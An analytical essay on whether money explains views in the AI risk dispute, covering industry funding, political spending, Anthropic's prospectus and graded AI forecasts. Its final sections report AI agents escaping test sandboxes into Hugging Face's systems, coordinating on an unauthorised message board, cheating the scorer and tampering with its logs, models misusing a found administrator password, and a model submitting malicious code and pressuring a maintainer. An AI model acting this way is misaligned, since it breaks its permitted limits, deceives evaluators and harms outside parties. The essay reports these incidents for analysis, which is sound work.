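Almost everyone in the dispute over AI risk thinks money explains other people's views. Some people who warn about AI say the companies manufacture doubt about the danger, as cigarette companies did. Some critics of the companies say they manufacture alarm, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, blamed the alarm on a few rich donors. These accusations can all be partly true, since a company can frighten the public about future systems while telling legislators that its current ones need no new rules.

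An interested party can manufacture alarm, just as it can manufacture doubt, by organising or spreading it for its own ends. An outsider assessing an accusation of either kind can ask how much money changed hands, whether any document shows what the payer wanted, and whether the payer could control what the experts said.

### Professors with industry money

By 2018 a few technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, had publicly doubted that machines far smarter than people were a serious danger. Their companies had an obvious reason to avoid regulation. But nobody was running advertising campaigns against the idea, and most sceptics argued politely in journals. Only two of the 45 known projects to build AI as versatile as a person dismissed concerns about the risk.

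The accusers could also point to research funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared Big Tech's support for universities with Big Tobacco's. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for signs of funding from 14 technology companies. Their wider measure also counted past jobs at the companies and support during graduate study.

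| Professors | Number | Direct funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

People usually repeat the 97 per cent figure, but it leaves out 16 professors whose finances Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't establish. With all 49 professors counted, the share is 65 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, because one grant listed on a website was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a fairly complete CV.

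Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. A company trying to buy off its critics would have had reason to favour them, so the direct grants look more like a by-product of the industry's general spending on AI research. The numbers are small, though, and predate ChatGPT. The ethics papers also included work on fairness, so some of these professors may never have written about extinction.

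Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, uses the 88 and 97 per cent figures to argue that industry influence probably skews the evidence on AI safety. The article appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine published by the Center for AI Safety, which itself takes a side in the dispute. Her better argument is about access to evidence. AI companies do a large share of safety research and have become more secretive since 2020. When they or their allies ask for proof of danger before any regulation, they are asking for evidence that the companies are often best placed to collect and free to withhold.

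### Control over what experts say

Companies have tried to control what their own researchers say. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She had written the paper, known as "stochastic parrots", with Emily Bender and others. Gebru objected and lost her job, and she and Google still disagree about whether she resigned.

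Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from saying that it existed. After Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about them, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Such an agreement works much like selective sharing, because the public hears from contented former employees but seldom from worried ones.

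No public document shows an AI company secretly paying outside experts to deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest documented cases concern other subjects. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it, and a former Google policy employee described using a professor to influence policy. They say they can't prove that Big Tech intends to distort research, and that we know the tobacco companies' intentions only because of litigation. The lack of such documents about AI companies is therefore only mildly reassuring.

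The clearest example of an interested party spreading doubt about AI risk is a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. He called the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error and described many of the people who hold it as a kind of cult. His firm has large investments in AI, and he was arguing against regulation. The essay resembles manufactured doubt in purpose, but he published it openly under his own name, and readers who knew his business could discount it accordingly.

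### The 2026 elections

AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't name their donors. The total includes money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders, and the two were often on opposite sides.

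The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit didn't spend the money on elections.

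*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost, and Leading the Future was then much more cautious about the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost.

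Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. It also reports a watchdog's allegation that this breaks disclosure rules.

These records are good evidence that part of the industry wants to delay regulation and will spend heavily to do it, but poor evidence of manufactured doubt. The networks mostly didn't argue about the science, and a campaign can delay action on AI without persuading voters that AI is safe. Some of the advertisements against Bores, for example, attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities.

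### Alarm as advertising

In March 2023, shortly after hundreds of researchers signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) argued that the startups selling AI wanted people to fear it. Emily Bender has long made a similar argument. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises a BBC article from May 2026 in which she called AI companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Critics in the BBC article said the warnings divert attention from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

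Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a story from the safety report that OpenAI voluntarily published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. According to the report, GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. The story spread around the world, but the report had left out the prompts and help that people gave the model. The omission made GPT-4 look more cunning than it was, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI intended this.

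Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the most ambitious version of the charge, arguing that AI companies reversed the tobacco industry's method: cigarette makers asked for more research into a present harm, while AI executives talk about future harms to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He notes that an American government report from 2016 and a European one from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that executives planned this, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

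His timing fits, but the warnings began earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were warning about machines smarter than people in the early 2000s, when there were no chatbots to sell, and Stuart Russell was giving the same warning by 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. As with Joseph Berkson's criticism of hospital studies, the argument came before any payment, though the companies may still have chosen to repeat it because it suited them.

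We can also check whether the companies acted as if they wanted the regulation they seemed to request. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI systems. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the big companies had spread alarm to win rules that would burden smaller rivals, they should have liked a bill to which those rivals had little reason to object. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

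This record counts against the idea that companies as a group raised the alarm to capture regulation. It fits a simpler explanation, in which executives found that warnings won them attention and a reputation for responsibility, then opposed rules that would have burdened them. The capture theory remains more plausible for Anthropic, which does fund groups that want regulation and markets itself as the careful company.

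Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2025 they reported three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI destroying humanity. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. Legislators with little time may be easier to distract than survey participants, so the experiments don't settle what happened in Brussels.

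Researchers and campaigners can benefit from alarm too. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that attention and praise for mild warnings encourage people to make stronger ones. It also mentions a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped promote the bill, had co-founded a company that sells AI safety testing. After critics pointed this out in 2024, he gave up his shares and continued to support the bill. Ng sells courses in AI and invests in AI startups, so he isn't a disinterested judge of other people's motives either.

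### A billion dollars from donors

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. She attributes much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds and which is now called Coefficient Giving.

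The donors disclosed a good deal of the money, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. The $1 billion covers many years and includes technical research on making AI safe, so it would be wrong to call all of it propaganda. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits.

Sacks cited an Ipsos poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In China, 83 per cent of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the figure was also low in Canada, at 40 per cent, and in the Netherlands, at 36 per cent. Unless the donors were equally active in those countries, something else must make people in rich Western countries wary of AI. A blogger sympathetic to effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't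 the donors' main concern.

Weiss-Blatt's map does support a more modest criticism. If one donor funds fifty groups because they are worried about AI, an outsider learns very little from the fact that all fifty are worried. This is the same selection effect as in industry funding, except that a philanthropist chooses the recipients instead of a company. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also funding fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. Both Open Philanthropy and the organisation that ran the fellowships denied steering the fellows' advice.

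Open Philanthropy has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, two sources of some of the best evidence about expert opinion. The shared funding is relevant, but the results don't look like propaganda. The institute published the sceptics' very low estimates of risk alongside the concerned group's, and AI Impacts reported that most researchers were optimistic. A sponsor that controlled the results would probably have suppressed those findings.

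The donors also have financial ties to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. The grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Tallinn and Moskovitz were later among the first investors in Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried's company invested $500 million. Campaign Legal Center reports that Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026. An Anthropic investor who funds a campaign to halt advanced AI is therefore risking a great deal of his own money, which is hard to reconcile with a profit motive, but he may benefit financially from funding a campaign for milder rules that Anthropic could easily meet.

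### What insiders gave up

Several insiders who warned about AI took more interest in its risks after leaving their companies, which we would not expect if they had given the warnings only to raise the value of their shares.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. He gave up little money by leaving, since he was 75 and had sold his startup to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. He risked more in reputation, because he was warning that the work that made him famous might prove disastrous. His warnings ended up making him better known, and he won a Nobel Prize the following year.

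Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who forecast AI progress, took a bigger risk. When he resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By his own account, he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the terms a month later and he kept the shares, but his refusal is no weaker as evidence, because he made the decision expecting to lose the money.

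Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that his shares would have vested two months later. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote. He still has a financial stake in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warnings could add to his losses by lowering the value of those shares if they frighten investors, or raise it slightly if they work as advertising for the whole industry.

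A warning from someone who stays at a company can be more surprising than one from someone who quits. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was talking about a failure in his own area, weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, so it is hard to explain his statement as an attempt to attract customers.

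*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the labs. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't check how many worked at the companies or what any of them stood to gain or lose. Their claim that the companies have struggled to control these models could delay products and bring in regulators, so it deserves more weight than their claim that the models are far more powerful than anything on sale, which is excellent publicity.

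The same test applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun argued for years that fears of AI catastrophe were overblown while he worked at Meta, which strict rules would have hurt. He left at the end of 2025 and hasn't changed his mind, so his Meta salary doesn't explain his opinion. His new company is developing an alternative to language models, which gives him a reason to say that language models are a dead end but no obvious reason to say that AI is safe.

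Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, and his job gave him access to information that outsiders lacked. But the refusal doesn't show that he was right, just as the Russian physicists' bet on global cooling didn't show that they were.

### Telling customers and telling investors

When a company warns about its own product, the warning is good evidence of what the company believes only if it would probably have kept quiet had it thought the product safe. A warning is therefore less informative when it brings commercial benefits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that thinks its models are dangerous would say so 80 per cent of the time. If warnings drive customers away, a company that thinks its models are safe might still issue one 5 per cent of the time. An outsider who initially thought both beliefs equally likely should, after hearing a warning,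 be 94 per cent confident that the company believes its models are dangerous. But if warnings attract customers and recruits, a company that thinks its models are safe might issue one 60 per cent of the time, and the outsider's confidence should rise only to 57 per cent.

Anthropic's warnings have had such a benefit. As the website The State of AI points out, they set the company apart from its competitors, and its reputation for safety attracted Coxon. The site also suggests that a prospectus is different, because a company can be sued for what it tells investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, so we can compare what it told the public with what it told investors.

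| Subject | In public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Speed | Amodei says that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures |
| Control | Hubinger says there is no plan yet | The company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" |

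Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the same document plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. Both have a point, because Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with the stronger warnings that Amodei and others at Anthropic give elsewhere.

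The length of Anthropic's risk section is less impressive than it looks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But much of the section is about leases, lawsuits and keeping staff, and by Mills's count Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words on its risks to Anthropic's 69,800. American law makes a company liable for leaving out an important risk and rarely punishes it for including a remote one, so lawyers include nearly everything. The sentence about existential risk therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it unsafe to omit, which is compatible with a probability of 20 per cent or a tenth of 1 per cent.

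That sentence also does the company little harm. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the subject. In one respect their task was easy, because an investor who fears extinction can't escape it by buying shares in another company, which would do just as badly.

Ordinary disasters are different because they can ruin one company without ruining the rest of the market. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a warning from the filing that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also says in the filing that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. An investor could reasonably pay less for the shares after reading either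 statement.

The most useful disclosure may be a smaller one, in which Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. An outsider can believe the account of the break-ins fairly readily, because it is specific and embarrassing to Anthropic, and the victims could confirm it. The reassurance about the models' goals helps Anthropic and rests on its own investigation, so someone with no financial stake in the company needs to check it.

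## Predictions and their results in the dispute over AI risk

People who warn about AI risk and sceptics both make claims about what AI will be able to do and when, whether AI systems will misbehave in particular ways, and whether this will end in catastrophe. Outsiders can check the claims about abilities and behaviour against events, much as James Annan and his opponents could check their predictions against the temperature. They can't check a claim about catastrophe in advance, and there may be nobody left to check it if the worst happens.

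### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that events have settled. On four of the AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

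| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This matters because superforecasters made up most of the sceptical side in the adversarial collaboration. All four results depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so, as with the bets on global warming, they are closer to one result than to four. The evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress is therefore weaker than the odds of about 65 to 1 that we would get by treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios between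 the columns.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would get and how fast machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would spread. Individual forecasters also did no better than two crude methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

The institute's newer expert panel made the same mistake about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the panel's forecasts, including his own. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd was more optimistic than most and predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but the best system had scored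 94 per cent by September. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Todd blames two errors for his underestimates of progress. He thought the faster progress seen since 2024 might fade, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged growth in test scores, which usually follow a kind of curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. He had been treating it as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12.

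The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. A median of 2054 allows some chance of a solution this early, but probably a small one. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. One enthusiast, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, had given a 60 per cent chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but his date was much closer than the researchers' median.

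AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September 2026 the website had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, all for expecting too much too soon. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. The institute fixed its questions before anyone knew the answers, so its record is a better guide to forecasters in general. The two records are compatible, since Todd also found that company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

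### Dates that moved both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He owes his reputation to his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could mistake the essay for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

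Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and we hear about Kokotajlo's essay because it turned out well, so the predictions he made after becoming known are a fairer test. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Many journalists misread the scenario as a confident prediction of the year. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and every other year less, can still expect the event to come after 2030.

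The scenario included dozens of figures that could turn out wrong. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. By mid-2025 the best system had scored 74.5 per cent on a standard coding test, compared with the 85 per cent they had expected. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and conceded that the section on China looked wrong, because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

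AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was an even chance of AI outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
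| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Forecasters then moved their dates earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

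The revisions went both ways, which is a good sign. A forecaster who can tell that their next revision will be to a later date should make it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that something other than evidence is driving them. The size of the changes is less reassuring. According to Lifland and colleagues, AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

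That 1.7 is derived from an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, but wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. So the November forecast is a response to uncertain evidence and shouldn't be counted as a prediction that came true. Tadepalli (2026) also objects, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, that METR measured how much AI helps with AI research, while people who expect slow progress mostly doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else. The METR estimate has no bearing on that doubt.

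### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced the best-known bet on AI progress in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The easier ones include following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game within hours. Two require professional skill, namely writing legal briefs without inventing cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The four hardest are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages the other six, Brundage needs at least two of these four to win.

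The loser donates to a charity the winner chooses, giving $20,000 if he is Brundage and $2,000 if he is Marcus. Both men also promised to donate their own sums whatever happened, so the result decides only who picks the charity. It would therefore be unwise to infer precise beliefs from the odds, which in an ordinary bet would require Brundage to be about 91 per cent sure of winning.

In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave Gary Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Marcus (2026) wrote in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that the number of the bet's tasks AI had solved still looked to be about zero. But he has a stake in that count, and it may already be too low, because by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The judges have broad discretion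 and may take months to decide.

Neither result of the bet would be much evidence about AI risk. Brundage thinks there should be brakes on AI development, and Marcus has asked for strict regulation. Both worry about AI, but they disagree about how fast it is improving.

An earlier bet began in 2022, when Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected human-level AI soon. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the terms, under which the two would win if AI achieved no more than one of several feats by the end of 2025. The feats ranged from high scores on mathematics and programming tests to a robot that could wash dishes and stack them without breaking any. Barnett conceded in March 2023, more than two years before the deadline, but he didn't ask Besiroglu to do the same.

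*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet that runs to the end of 2026. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gave himself roughly a one in four chance of winning, and his opponent (another Marcus) gave him about 4 per cent. The terms depend on company revenues, and one threshold is annual revenue below $400 million for Anthropic. Todd reports that in September Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion, more than 150 times that. Share prices could halve without helping Remmelt, so any report of who won should explain that the bet was about revenue.

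### Sceptics' claims against the results

Eric Schmidt correctly predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus has been more accurate in disputing predictions of human-level AI within a year or two, and he was right that invented facts would remain a problem. His record so far suggests that he is a useful check on people who expect too much too soon, but underestimates what AI can do in subjects where a computer can verify the answers.

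Yann LeCun said on a podcast in January 2022 that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he gave a more general argument. Language models write one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

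(1 − e)^n

which shrinks rapidly as answers get longer. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. But a three-hour programming task can easily take 10,000 tokens, and AI was succeeding at such tasks 80 per cent of the time by April 2026. For the formula to give 80 per cent, fatal errors would have to be as rare as 1 in 45,000 tokens. Either they are that rare or, more likely, models often notice and correct their mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for.

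LeCun also predicted in 2023 that nobody in their right mind would be using this kind of model five years later. That could still come true by 2028, but only with a remarkable reversal. His broader claim that language models won't reach human-level intelligence is still open. His argument that people will keep control of more capable systems is also open, and it doesn't depend on how long an answer a language model can write.

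Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made claims mostly about adoption, which they expected to take decades. The lack of any large effect on employment or output fits their view, but it also fits that of forecasters who expect the effects to come suddenly. Adoption was somewhat faster than most of the expert panel predicted. Panellists had expected workers to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself. To his credit, he named in advance what would change his mind. But he and the AI Futures Project could easily disagree about whether it had happened, because AI already does part of the work of building its successors.

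### Warners' early dates

Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for years while building it, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't, and writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't reply. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027, and again ignored a bet offer. Refusing a bet someone else proposed is weak evidence against him, especially since $1 million is trivial to him. Postponing the date without mentioning the earlier prediction is worse, because his audience can't learn from the miss.

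Anthropic predicted that powerful AI, roughly a system as capable as Nobel prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, put the chance of that at about 6 per cent and gave the company some credit for committing to a prediction. So if the prediction fails, it will count against Anthropic, not everyone who warns about AI.

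Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. If that doesn't happen by November 2027, how much we should discount his judgment depends on the probability he had in mind. The lack of a takeover would count heavily against him if he had put the chance at 90 per cent, but barely if he had put it at 10 per cent, because he would have thought a takeover unlikely.

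### Misbehaviour, predicted and observed

People who warned about AI risk described some kinds of misbehaviour long before any system was capable of them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of what is now called instrumental convergence. In 2016 Dario Amodei and five colleagues, including Christiano, described "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision.

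Something like this happened on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on their hacking skills when some broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with its logs. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

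The cheating matches the 2016 prediction closely. The break-in also fits Omohundro's idea that systems will seek whatever access helps them reach a goal. But the investigators described agents trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to take power or survive.

Even some people who had warned about AI risk hadn't expected an incident like the Hugging Face attack so soon. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter on her post offered the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. A sceptic could add that OpenAI had asked the system to hack and it did, and that the isolation failed as computer security often does.

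The simpler reading is plausible, but most people who warn about AI risk would accept it. Omohundro's argument requires only a machine that pursues its goal by whatever means work, not one that hates people or longs for freedom. The incident is harder to reconcile with the view that language models merely string words together, since hundreds of agents built on one another's work for days. Narayanan and Kapoor put their trust in monitoring and limits on access. The incident shows that such limits can fail at a leading company, but not that better ones would.

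Experiments can separate these readings better than an argument about one incident, and the UK AI Security Institute reported some in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. The incident happened that July, during one of the institute's tests, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. A sceptic can fairly point out that the test had internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off.

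The institute then replayed the scenario with changes. If the model had attacked because it treated the scenario as a game, attacks should have become less common when it was told that the target was a real, unconnected person. They didn't, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This result supports the warners. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which supports people who expect companies to fix such problems as they find them. But the newer models also described the scenario as a test more often, and they may have behaved better for that reason.

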